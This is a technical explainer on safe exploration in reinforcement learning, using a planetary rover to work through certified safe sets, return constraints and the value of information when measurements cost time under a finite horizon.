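# Safe exploration with limited time: planning measurements by their value and their cost

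## What safe exploration is and what it spends

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown environment without doing serious damage. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a controller, improves by acting and observing the rewards that follow. Most reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, and errors that do little harm in a board game can crash a helicopter or injure a patient. A safe explorer may therefore enter a state only once its data show that the state is safe enough.

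The usual example is a planetary rover, which lands on ground that its operators have seen only from orbit. Some of that ground is too steep for it, and the operators cannot steer it around every rock. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) notes that the Mars Science Laboratory can drive 20 meters before new instructions reach it, and that it can climb slopes of at most 30°.

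Suppose such a rover has 100 time steps, called its horizon, before its mission ends. Measuring the ground shows the rover where else it can go, and some of those places may hold better samples. But measuring takes steps and energy that the rover could have used to collect samples nearby. The value of reaching a new hillside therefore falls as the mission goes on, from a lot with 90 steps left to almost nothing with three.

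### The task as a decision process

A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety limit. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

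Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a version that fits the rover well. Each state s is a patch of ground. The actions are to stay or to move one patch up, down, left or right, and the agent can predict exactly where each action leads. Two functions are unknown at the start: the reward r(s), which for the rover is the scientific worth of a patch, and the safety function g(s). The agent must keep g(s) at or above a safety threshold h in every state it enters. With a horizon of T steps, the task is to

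maximize r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_T), subject to g(s_t) ≥ h at every step t.

This is only one way to write a safety limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven. One of the most popular caps the expected total of some cost over an episode. Another caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends a cap on the total for quantities such as energy consumption, and a limit at every step for avoiding accidents. A rover needs both, because it can make up for high energy use on one day by using less on others, but it can't make up for a rollover that way.

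Two assumptions make the problem solvable. First, the agent begins in a safe starting set, a few states already known to be safe. Without it, no first move would be allowed. Second, the safety function g is smooth, so nearby states have similar values. If g could jump arbitrarily from one patch to the next, the rover could learn nothing about a new patch from the ones it had measured, and it could never leave the patches it started on. A common smoothness assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which means that g changes by at most a constant L per unit of distance.

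### Judging ground before driving on it

A Gaussian process turns smoothness into numbers. It is a probability model over whole functions, and for every state it gives a predicted value μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which expresses how uncertain the prediction is. A measurement pulls the predictions around it toward the observed value and shrinks the uncertainty there. The effect fades with distance, at a rate that the modeler fixes by choosing a kernel, a function that says how strongly the values at two states correlate. Together the two numbers give a confidence interval:

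μ(s) ± √β · σ(s)

A larger β makes a wider interval and a more cautious agent.

This example has five patches in a row, states 1 to 5, one step apart. The safety measure g(s) is 30° minus the slope of patch s. Turchetta and colleagues allowed their simulated rover only 25°, to keep a margin, so h = 5 here, and √β = 2. Images from orbit give a rough estimate of g for each patch, with a standard deviation of 5°, and suggest a crater wall at state 5. Errors in estimates d steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^d. The rover starts on state 1, its safe starting set, and measures g there exactly, getting 14°, which is 2° above the orbital estimate. The model then raises its estimate by 0.9 of that difference at state 2 and by 0.81 of it at state 3. The standard deviation d steps from state 1 is now 5·√(1 − 0.9^(2d)).

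| State | Estimate from orbit | Prediction after measuring state 1 | Confidence interval | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 | exact | certified |
| 2 | 12 | 13.8 | 9.4 to 18.2 | certified |
| 3 | 8 | 9.6 | 3.8 to 15.5 | possibly safe |
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 1.6 to 15.3 | possibly safe |
| 5 | −6 | −4.7 | −12.2 to 2.9 | ruled out |

Before the measurement, the interval for state 2 ran from 2 to 22, and its lower end was too low to permit entry. Now the whole interval lies above 5, so one reading on the rover's current patch has certified state 2 as safe before the rover has ever been there.

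The lower end of the interval clears the threshold in states 1 and 2, so they form the certified safe set, which many papers call the "pessimistic" set. The upper end clears the threshold in states 1 to 4, so the data have not yet ruled them out, and they form the optimistic safe set. The rover may drive only in the certified set. Further measurements could change the status only of states 3 and 4, which are in the optimistic set but not the certified set.

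An expander is a certified state where a favorable measurement could certify further states. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes a test that assumes a noiseless measurement at the state equals the top of its interval, then checks whether an uncertified state would clear the threshold. At state 2 the top is 18.2, and a reading that high would raise the lower bound at state 3 to 9.2, so state 2 is an expander. State 1 is not, since a second exact reading there would add nothing. The actual reading at state 2 may be lower than 18.2. It must be at least 13.5 to certify state 3, which has a probability of about 55% under the model.

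The older, stricter certification rule uses the constant L. It counts a state as safe if some certified state's lower bound, minus L times the distance between the two states, is still above h. In the row of five, the orbital estimates drop by 13° between states 4 and 5, so L would have to be about 13. From state 1, the rule then gives state 2 a bound of 14 − 13 = 1, well below the threshold, so the rover stays where it is. A single constant has to cover the steepest drop on the map. This may be one reason why, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) observes, some popular methods leave L out when they compute the safe set. Those methods then depend more heavily on the Gaussian process being right. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) instead drops the Gaussian process and proves that a known L and a simple weighted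 average of nearby measurements are enough to guarantee safety.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of optimizing without ever leaving a certified set, with an algorithm called SafeOpt. SafeOpt looks for the best of many possible decisions, such as the settings of a medical device. A single unknown function scores the decisions, and every decision SafeOpt tries must score at least h. In each round, SafeOpt computes the certified set and finds the expanders in it, along with the decisions in it that could still be the best. It then tries whichever of these is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe decision and comes within a chosen tolerance of the best decision it can safely reach. Like any other safe method, it may miss a better decision that lies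 beyond a region of unsafe ones.

On 100 random functions, with 100 safe starting points each, SafeOpt ended closer to the optimum on average than a greedier rule that always tries the decision with the highest upper bound among those certified as safe. The greedy rule sometimes got stuck because it skipped unrewarding decisions just above the safety threshold and so never expanded the safe set past them. A measurement that yields little reward can therefore still be useful if it helps certify other decisions as safe.

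### The way back

SafeOpt can try any certified decision next, whatever it tried before. A rover, however, has to drive to its next location and be able to leave it afterwards. A state therefore joins the certified set only if, besides being safe, it is reachable and returnable. A state is reachable if one action leads to it from a state already in the set, and returnable if a path through safe states leads from it back to the set.

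Suppose the rover can roll down a ledge from state 2 to state 3 but cannot climb back up. It measures state 2 and gets a good reading of 15°, which raises the lower bound at state 3 to 6.3. State 3 is now safe enough to stand on, but the rover still should not go there, because it would be stuck there for the rest of its mission. Turchetta and colleagues built the return test into their algorithm, SafeMDP. In simulation, a rover without the test soon reached a spot where it had no safe move.

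The concern with return goes back to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). They pointed out that most exploration methods assume an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. Physical machines often violate this assumption. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed restricting the agent to policies (rules that choose an action in each situation) that keep it able to return. Someone may recall the agent at some moment, perhaps because fuel is running low. A policy is safe at level δ if a return plan then brings the agent home with probability at least δ.

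The return plan has to be a single plan. In one of their examples, two maps are equally likely, and each has a different way home. The agent cannot tell which map is true, so going out is unsafe even though a way home certainly exists. In another example, two policies pass through the same state and use the same action there, but one is safe and the other is sure to end in a trap, so a list of safe states is not enough in general. The later work on certified sets can use lists of states because it assumes that every move has a known and certain result, which leaves only g to learn.

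Deciding whether a policy of the required safety exists is NP-hard, which in practice rules out exact solutions for large maps. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can handle, and tested it on a simulated 2-by-1-kilometer area of Mars for 15,000 steps. They scored each explorer by how much it reduced the uncertainty (the entropy) of the height map. The reduction was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90, and 35,975 at 0.70. With no safety condition it was only 3,214, because the explorer soon got stuck in a crater. The exact figures come from one patch of terrain and should not carry much weight, but the pattern makes sense. Some caution helps the agent learn more by keeping it moving, and beyond that point, more caution reduces how much it learns.

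### What exploration spends

Time steps are the most obvious resource that exploration uses. The rover needs them to take a reading and often needs more to drive to the site. Sensors also use energy, and outside robotics the corresponding resource is usually money, which pays for a laboratory test or an hour on a machine.

Forgone reward is harder to notice because it doesn't drain the battery. While the rover maps a barren slope, it collects no samples. Wachi and Sui simulated a Mars rover that finished exploring which areas were safe before it began seeking reward. It earned 49% of the reward that a rover with full knowledge of the map would have earned. It took no unsafe actions, but it spent much of its time learning about ground it did not need.

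Some measurements are harmful in themselves. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on data from electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats, where the only way to learn what a setting does is to apply it. Bad settings are often painful and set back rehabilitation, so the measurement leaves the subject in a worse state before the next one. Similarly, a rover can leave itself worse off by churning up loose sand to test its grip.

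The last item is the permitted probability of failure. In the row of five, √β = 2 left state 3 uncertified. Turchetta and colleagues used β = 2 in their experiments, so √β is about 1.41. This raises the lower bound at state 3 from 3.8 to 5.5, and the rover may enter without taking another measurement. Under the model, there is still a chance of about 6% that state 3 is too steep, so the mission has accepted a risk in place of a measurement. It cannot do so indefinitely, because risks accumulate over the steps of a run.

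Computing time can also matter on a small onboard processor. The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. On Mars terrain data, Murali and colleagues' simpler estimator finished the exploration phase in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for a method based on Gaussian processes, but they acknowledge that it expands the safe set more conservatively and needs more iterations. This makes it a poor choice for a rover that has a fast processor but can take only a few steps.

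### Budgets, prices and horizons

A plan can account for the same use of resources in two ways. A hard budget sets a maximum, such as 100 steps or 12 drillings, so the planner may have to skip a useful measurement to leave room for a better one. A penalty per measurement sets no maximum but subtracts a fixed amount from the reward each time, so any measurement that adds more reward than the penalty subtracts is worth taking.

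The two can be linked by a penalty λ on each unit of cost. The agent maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and its designer raises λ until the expected cost fits the budget. Wachi and colleagues trace the family of Lagrangian methods to this technique. But a penalty that keeps the average cost within the budget will let some runs exceed it, and a rover that runs short of power cannot use what another rover saved. When the limit is on accumulated harm, it helps to keep a running total. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. When the sum reaches the safety budget, a conservative fallback policy takes over.

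How long an agent should keep measuring also depends on when reward counts. A rover that gathers samples as it goes accumulates reward along the way, so it gives up reward at every step it spends measuring. A physician looking for the best stimulation setting cares mainly about the final choice, the setting the patient will keep. SafeOpt addresses this second problem. If only the final choice counts and the budget has no other use, the agent might as well use all of it for measurements. An agent with cumulative reward should usually stop much sooner. Guarantees for one problem do not carry over to the other. Wendl and colleagues warn that a method with a guarantee only for its final policy may perform poorly while it explores.

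Much of the theory has no fixed horizon and instead uses discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. This is equivalent to a constant chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the mission ends, as with Moldovan and Abbeel's recall time. With γ = 0.99, the agent can expect about 100 more steps, whether it has already taken 10 or 90.

The difference between discounting and a fixed horizon matters greatly for planning measurements. Suppose certifying state 3 would raise the rover's earnings by 0.2 per step from then on. With γ = 0.99, the improvement is worth 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, no matter when the rover certifies the state. With a fixed horizon, it is worth 20 when 100 steps are left, 2 when ten are left, and nothing at the end. A discounted agent will therefore give up as much reward for a measurement on its last day as on its first, if it knows equally little on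 both. A rover with a known end date should give up less as the end approaches, so its plan has to keep track of the time left.

Planning the rover's measurements raises several questions. Is the reading at state 2, with its 55% chance of opening state 3, worth the budget it uses? That depends on its value of information, the improvement in expected payoff from deciding after the reading instead of before it. If the budget allows several readings, which combination is best, given that some are useful only together and others give the same information? Which uncertain states matter, when the best route may never go near most of them? How far away are they, and what can the rover measure on the way? When should it stop expanding the safe set and use the ground it has? If checking its own position also uses budget, at which steps should it check? Is the finished plan still sound when the small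 risks of all its steps are added up, or when the terrain model is wrong?

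## When one measurement is worth its cost

A measurement is worth taking when it improves the decisions that follow by more than it costs. Around 1960, statisticians worked out how to calculate this improvement, mainly for businesses that could pay for a survey or a trial before committing themselves. The same calculation applies to a rover, but the main cost is time, and time spent measuring leaves less time to use what the rover learns.

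### Value of information

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, consider an agent choosing among acts whose payoffs depend on an unknown state of the world. With no further data, the agent picks the act with the highest expected payoff. If it takes a measurement first, a reading that leaves its choice unchanged is worth nothing, while one that makes it switch is worth the difference between the expected payoffs of the new act and the old one, both calculated with the updated probabilities. The agent doesn't know in advance which reading it will get, so the value of information is the average over all possible readings. Subtracting the expected cost of the measurement gives what they call the expected net gain of sampling.

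Write u(a, θ) for the payoff of act a when the true state is θ, and z for the reading. A perfect measurement reveals θ itself, and a noisy one reveals only z. Their values are

perfect: E[ max over a of u(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ u(a, θ) ]

noisy: E[ max over a of E[ u(a, θ) | z ] ] − max over a of E[ u(a, θ) ]

Both lines subtract the payoff of the best act chosen without measuring. With a perfect measurement, the agent can pick the best act for each true state, while with a noisy one it can only pick the best act for each reading. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives these formulas in the form health economists now use, along with a version for learning one of several unknowns exactly. A rover that could measure a hillside's slope perfectly but not the firmness of its soil would need that version.

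Neither value can be negative for an agent that maximizes expected payoff, because the agent could always ignore the reading. No real instrument can be worth more than a perfect one, so if a test costs more than perfect information is worth, the agent can rule it out without working out how accurate it is. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend starting with this check, since the perfect value is usually much easier to compute.

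*Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) credits Ronald Howard, whose *Information Value Theory* appeared in 1966, with laying the groundwork for the concept in decision theory. In all of this work, information is valuable only if it changes a decision. Suppose a patch of ground is poorer than the one the rover already stands on. Finding out whether the patch is safe may remove much uncertainty, but the rover will stay where it is either way, so the finding is worth nothing. Moldovan and Abbeel's entropy score therefore suits a mapping mission, but it would reward a sample-collecting rover for surveying ground it will never use.

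A small piece of information often has no value because it doesn't change the decision. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) gives the example of a person who buys no insurance against a loss they consider very unlikely. If news shifts the probability only slightly, they still buy no insurance, so the news is worth exactly zero.

The agent can subtract a measurement's cost from its value only if both are in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director considering whether to replace an old drug with a new one. The director can measure both the result of the choice and the cost of a further trial in patients cured, since the trial affects how many of its participants are cured. For a rover the natural unit is reward, so the cost of a measurement is mainly the reward the rover forgoes while taking it.

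### A perfect scan and the time left

Suppose the rover has T steps left. Known ground earns r₀ per step. A nearby hillside earns D more per step if it is safe, which has probability p, and the rover may not enter until it knows. A perfect scan takes k steps, during which the rover earns nothing. Without the scan, the rover stays on known ground and earns r₀T. With the scan, it has T − k steps left to earn in, and expects

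(T − k)(r₀ + pD).

The difference splits into a value and a cost. The information is worth pD for each of the T − k steps in which the rover can act on it, and the scan costs the r₀k that the rover would have earned in the meantime. The scan pays only if pD(T − k) is greater than r₀k, which rearranges to

T > k(1 + r₀/(pD)).

If r₀ = 1, D = 2, p = 0.4 and k = 4, the hillside adds 0.8 per step on average, and the break-even point is 4 × (1 + 1/0.8) = 9 steps. The rover needs four steps to scan and five more to make up the four units of reward it gave up. With nine steps left, its expected reward is 9 whether or not it scans. Scanning raises the expected reward from 20 to 28.8 with 20 steps left, but lowers it from 6 to 3.6 with six left.

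The break-even point depends heavily on how much better the new ground might be. If safe hillside yielded only 0.5 more reward per step instead of 2, the rover would need more than 24 steps for the scan to be worthwhile. If known ground yielded no reward, the rover would lose nothing by scanning, and any time left after the scan would justify it. If the scan also drains battery energy worth c units of reward, the condition becomes T > k + (r₀k + c)/(pD). Draining energy worth two units of reward moves the break-even point from 9 steps to 11.5.

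The formula also applies to the rover in the row of five patches, whose reading at state 2 had a 55% chance of certifying state 3. Here p is just the chance that the measurement leads to entry. If the payoffs are the same as on the hillside and the reading takes four steps, the break-even point is 4 × (1 + 1/1.1), or about 7.6 steps, ignoring the small chance that certified ground is unsafe. The reading is therefore worth taking when eight or more steps are left.

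The same condition also limits how long a scan may take. With these payoffs, k must be less than 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, of the time left. Since no instrument is more accurate than a perfect one, a test of any accuracy that always takes longer than this is a waste.

This assumes that the rover's designers know p. They may have two terrain models that fit the orbital images equally well but give different values of p. Iskandar suggests computing the value of information under every probability that the evidence allows and checking whether the recommendation changes. If p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, the break-even point runs from 14 steps down to about 7.3. With 20 steps left, the rover should scan whatever p is; with five, it should not; and with ten, the answer depends on which terrain model is right. A cautious designer might judge each plan by its expected payoff under the worst admissible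 p, which here means scanning only with more than 14 steps left. Iskandar treats that as a separate calculation and proves that the value of information to such a designer can exceed the ordinary value under every admissible p.

### Noisy tests and an entry threshold

Real instruments are sometimes wrong. Suppose the rover's only instrument is a quick test that takes two steps, during which the rover earns nothing. It reads "clear" with probability 0.9 if the hillside is safe and 0.1 if it is not, and errors in repeated tests are independent. The mission rules allow the rover to enter only when it is at least 95% sure that the hillside is safe. If it enters and the hillside is unsafe, it gets stuck and earns nothing more.

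The rover begins with a belief of 40%. By Bayes' rule, a clear reading raises this to

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 86%,

which is not enough. A second clear reading raises it to 0.324/0.330, or about 98%, and the rover may go in. One plan is therefore to test once, give up on the hillside if the reading is not clear, and otherwise test once more.

| Readings | Probability | Final belief that the hillside is safe | Decision | Expected payoff |
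|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not clear | 0.58 | 7% | stay on known ground | T − 2 |
| Clear, then not clear | 0.09 | 40% | stay on known ground | T − 4 |
| Clear, then clear | 0.33 | 98% | enter | 2.945(T − 4) |

The figure 2.945 is the three units that safe hillside pays per step, multiplied by the 98.2% chance that it is safe. Weighting the payoffs by their probabilities gives

0.58(T − 2) + 0.09(T − 4) + 0.972(T − 4) = 1.642T − 5.408.

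Staying put earns T, so the plan pays when 0.642T is greater than 5.408, that is, from nine steps left.

With nine steps left, the noisy plan earns 9.37 and the perfect four-step scan earns only 9. The rule that no instrument beats a perfect one applies when both take the same amount of time, but the noisy plan spends only 2.84 steps on testing on average because it abandons most bad hillsides after two. With 12 or more steps left, the perfect scan is better because accuracy then matters more than speed.

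Suppose a rover decides one test at a time using a myopic rule, which values each measurement as if it were the last one before acting. After one clear reading, the probability that the new ground is safe is 86%, which is still too low for the rover to enter. After one reading that is not clear, the probability is 7%. The rover would stay on known ground in either case, so the rule gives the first test a value of zero. Since the test also takes two steps, the rover never runs it. With 100 steps left, it earns 100, while the two-test plan would have earned about 159.

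The same rule handles the second test correctly. If a rover already had one clear reading, another test would be worth taking with as few as four steps left. The only problem is that the rule's estimate of the first test's value leaves out that it makes the second one worthwhile.

Myopic rules are common because they take little computation. One of the best known, the knowledge gradient, chooses each measurement by its one-step value (Guha, 2026, *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*). A partial remedy is to treat the pair of tests as a single choice. The expander test from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* instead avoids the problem by assuming a noiseless measurement. A real sensor comes close to that only after many readings, so the test in effect values a state by what many readings could show. It can therefore identify a site that needs several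 readings, but it doesn't account for whether the rover has time to take them.

### Why the value jumps

Suppose an engineer can improve the quick test, and the rover will use it only once. Suppose also that the test is equally accurate whether or not the hillside is safe. For one clear reading to raise the rover's probability that the hillside is safe from 40% to 95%, the test must be right at least 96.6% of the time. Any accuracy from 50% to 96% is worth nothing, because even at 96% a clear reading raises the probability only to 94%. At 97%, the test is worth 0.76 per remaining step, nearly as much as the 0.80 of perfect information.

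The jump comes from the entry threshold. An agent that only maximizes expected reward switches acts at the belief where both are equally good, so a reading that just tips it over is worth almost nothing, and the value rises gradually from there. The threshold keeps the rover out until it is 95% certain, well past the point where entering has the higher expected reward. At that certainty, the expected reward per step is 2.85 on the hillside and 1 on known ground, so the rover gains the full 1.85 per step as soon as it crosses the threshold.

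Even without a threshold, information need not show diminishing returns. The classic result is a 1984 theorem by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, which Chade and Schlee (2001) state roughly as follows in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. The available measurements are indexed by a number that starts at zero for no information. If the probabilities of the readings change smoothly as the number rises from zero, and the agent's best decision does not jump there, then the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If more information eventually becomes useful, the value curve must start flat and steepen later, so returns increase over some range.

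An agent that buys information at a fixed price per unit will therefore buy nothing until the price falls to some level, and then buy a large amount at once. The rover similarly takes either no tests or two.

In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) considers an agent with finitely many acts, each of which is best over some region of beliefs. If the agent's belief lies inside one of these regions, a measurement that moves it only slightly doesn't change which act is best, so the measurement is worthless. But Whitmeyer also shows that this result depends on how we measure the quantity of information. If quantity means the average distance that beliefs move, under a suitable measure of distance, and the agent can choose the most useful experiment of each size, then the marginal value of information never increases with quantity and is positive even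 for the first small amount.

This is because the agent can choose a small chance of a decisive answer over a weak hint. A scanner that reveals the truth one time in ten, and otherwise shows nothing, is worth a tenth as much as a perfect scan. But a rover has only the sensors it was launched with, and if those give only hints, Whitmeyer's favorable result does not help it.

Measuring by the number of tests instead of their accuracy doesn't give diminishing returns either. The next table gives the value of a batch of quick tests for each step the rover has left afterwards, before subtracting the time they take. The rover decides only after the whole batch is complete. The last column drops the 95% rule and lets the rover enter whenever entering has the higher expected payoff.

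| Tests in the batch | Value with the 95% rule | Value without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.460 |
| 2 | 0.642 | 0.478 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.561 |
| 4 | 0.756 | 0.566 |
| Perfect information | 0.800 | 0.600 |

Without the rule, the rover would enter at once on its initial 40% belief, for an expected 1.2 per step. The first test adds 0.460 to that, the second 0.018 and the third 0.083, so the returns fall and then rise again. The second test adds little because one clear and one unclear reading cancel out, returning the rover to its initial belief. Chade and Schlee construct an example in which each additional observation adds more value than the last, and conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any fairly general model. They also cite a result of Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith that the marginal value of independent observations eventually falls. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013),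 in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, therefore look for diminishing returns only in a restricted class of decision problems.

Increasing returns matter when there is more than one place to measure. Suppose the rover has time for two tests and there are two equally promising hillsides. One test on each is worth nothing under the 95% rule, while two on the same hillside are worth 0.642 per step. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, found the same thing in problems with no safety rule. An agent choosing the best of many identical-looking alternatives often does better by ignoring some of them than by spreading its measurements evenly.

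The middle column of the table also shows, oddly, that three tests are worth less than two. After two clear readings the rover is 98% sure and may enter. If a third reading is not clear, its confidence falls to 86% and it may not enter, although entering would still yield 2.57 per step on average. Its expected payoff would have been higher without the third test. An agent can normally ignore a reading that doesn't help it, but not when a safety rule is based on all the data.

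Operations researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s. A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a given probability, as in the rover's 95% rule. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example with such a constraint where noisy information has negative value and perfect information is even worse. The constraint tolerates failure in a few cases, but an agent that learns exactly which cases those are can no longer use that tolerance. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, gave a numerical example of how hard it is to make sense of the value of information within this framework.

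The rover's designers presumably set the 95% rule because they think a stuck rover is a much bigger loss than the samples it fails to collect. Suppose they express that loss as a penalty, measured in samples. With 100 steps left, known ground earns 100, and entering at 95% certainty earns an expected 285 minus 5% of the penalty. The two are equal when the penalty is 3,700. Now suppose a rover with two clear readings and 100 steps left takes a third test that uses no time. If the designers count only samples and enforce the 95% rule separately, the test lowers the expected payoff by 18. If they instead subtract 3,700 for getting stuck and let the rover maximize what remains, the same test raises the expected payoff by about 43. The test's value looks negative in the first case only because the payoff leaves out the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

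However, a fixed penalty corresponds to different thresholds at different stages of a mission. With ten steps left and the same penalty of 3,700, the rover should enter only if entry is at least 99.5% likely to be safe, because there is much less to gain. A designer who keeps the threshold at 95% to the end accepts the same risk for less and less gain.

### Solving the problem exactly

To value the first test correctly, the rover has to take into account what it would do after each reading, and after each reading that might follow. Backward induction does this by starting at the end of the mission and working towards the present. Let V(b, t) be the most the rover can expect to earn with belief b that the hillside is safe and t steps left. It has up to three options:

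- stay on known ground for the rest of the mission, for t
- enter, if b is at least 0.95, for 3bt
- test, for the average of V(b′, t − 2) over the possible readings, where b′ is the belief after the reading

V(b, t) is the largest of these. The rover never does better by waiting on known ground and testing later, because the result would then be useful for less time. With no time left, V is zero. The planner computes V with one step left, then two, and so on, using the values it has already computed.

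In this example, clear and unclear readings cancel exactly, so the belief depends only on how many more clear readings there have been than unclear ones. A lead of one means 86% and a lead of two means 98%. Take a rover with nine steps left and no readings. If its first test is clear, it will have seven steps left and a belief of 86%. A second test will then leave it with five steps, which are worth 2.945 each if the reading is clear, with probability 0.786, and 1 each otherwise. So V(86%, 7) = 0.786 × 14.73 + 0.214 × 5 ≈ 12.64, better than the 7 from staying. If the first test is not clear, staying for seven steps is best. Together,

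V(40%, 9) = 0.42 × 12.64 + 0.58 × 7 ≈ 9.37.

This is the payoff of the two-test plan, so that plan is the best one with nine steps left, and it remains the best up to 12. From 13 steps on, a rover that gets one clear and one unclear reading is back at its initial belief of 40% with at least nine steps left, so it should start again. With 30 or more steps left, it should also take another test after a single unclear reading.

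The rover should not test further once it is two clear readings ahead. Raiffa and Schlaifer's ceiling, the value of perfect information, shows this without further induction. The rover is then 98.2% certain that the hillside is safe, so perfect information would help only in the 1.8% of cases where it is unsafe, by keeping the rover on known ground, which earns 1 per step. That is worth 0.018 per step, while two steps of testing lose nearly 6, so even a perfect two-step test would not be worthwhile with fewer than 326 steps left.

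With 100 steps left, the different approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Myopic rule, which never tests | 100 |
| Two-test plan | 158.8 |
| Exact solution with the noisy test | 169.6 |
| Perfect four-step scan | 172.8 |
| Knowing the answer from the start | 180 |

Most of the improvement comes from planning two tests ahead instead of one. Planning the whole sequence adds another 11 units, mainly by keeping safe hillsides that would have been abandoned under the two-test plan after one misleading reading.

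The same method works, in principle, for any problem of this kind. The planner treats the agent's beliefs as part of its state, so a state consists of where the agent is and what it believes about the world, and a measurement is an action that changes those beliefs. Researchers call this a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009) describes the exact solution for a finite horizon: list every combination of state and belief that the agent could reach by the last step, and work back from there. The solution needs no separate bonus for curiosity. As *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, a reduction in uncertainty counts only for the future reward it could bring, as the value of information requires.

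Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, give the recursion for an agent that must identify the true hypothesis after N queries. After the last query, the value of a data history is the probability of the most likely hypothesis given those data. The value of each shorter history is the expected value of the next history under the best query. For an agent that may stop at any time, they add a stopping action and subtract one unit for each further query. Both recursions run over complete data histories, which quickly become too numerous to list.

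The rover's single hillside is easy because five beliefs cover every case that matters, from two unclear readings ahead to two clear readings ahead. A table of those beliefs over 100 steps has only 500 entries. Ten independent hillsides have 5¹⁰ combinations of beliefs, nearly ten million, for every value of the time left, and twenty have about 95 trillion. Ground that varies smoothly is harder still because a reading on one patch changes the beliefs about all its neighbors. If the reading is a number of degrees instead of "clear" or "not clear", there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

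When the agent must also learn where its actions lead, the growth can be just as fast. In an example from *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, the number of reachable combinations of state and belief quadruples with each step ahead, to about a million after ten steps and far more than any computer's memory could hold after 100. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the exact equation computationally intractable. According to *Learning is planning* (2012), finding a decision within a small error of the best one is easier, but still intractable in general.

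The problem can remain hard even when simplified. Guha studies an agent that makes a fixed number of measurements of independent alternatives and then picks one, with no reward along the way, no travel and no safety limit. Exact dynamic programming still takes exponential time in general. The problem is NP-hard when the alternatives cost different amounts to measure, as they almost always will for a rover that has to drive to each site. Practical planners therefore approximate, for instance by simulating only a limited number of measurements ahead. Russo and colleagues instead train a neural network on many simulated problems to estimate the values that exact dynamic programming would produce.

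## Planning several measurements under a fixed budget

A rover with twenty sites to measure can't work out the exact plan by backward induction, so it needs a shortcut. It can rank measurements by gain per unit of cost, choose those whose gain exceeds their weighted cost, or simulate only the next few measurements. Most of the work on these shortcuts comes from Bayesian optimization, the search for the best input to a function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or other resources. Each evaluation is a measurement, and the model of the function is usually a Gaussian process.

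The usual measure of gain is expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the next value will exceed the best one found so far, counting zero when it falls short. If measurements are exact and the agent must finally choose something it has measured, expected improvement equals the myopic value of information.

### Gain per unit cost

Suppose the rover has ten steps to survey alternatives before it settles on one site for the rest of its mission. Its present site is worth 10 units of reward. Each of ten nearby patches has a 50% chance of being worth 11, and a distant crater has a 40% chance of being worth 20. Otherwise, these alternatives are worth nothing, but the rover can always stay where it is.

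| Site | Steps to survey | Expected improvement | Improvement per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each nearby patch | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crater | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |

A rover that ranks sites by improvement per step surveys a patch first. That leaves nine steps, too few for the crater, so the rover can only survey more patches. It gains at most 1 unit, and 0.999 on average, while surveying the crater would have gained 4. If the rover had 100 steps and the crater took all 100 to survey, for an expected improvement of 40, the rover would still survey a patch first and gain at most 1.

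Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* that the best plan can outperform the ratio rule by an arbitrarily large factor. The rule gives full credit for a small improvement on the current best result, even when a later measurement would probably surpass it.

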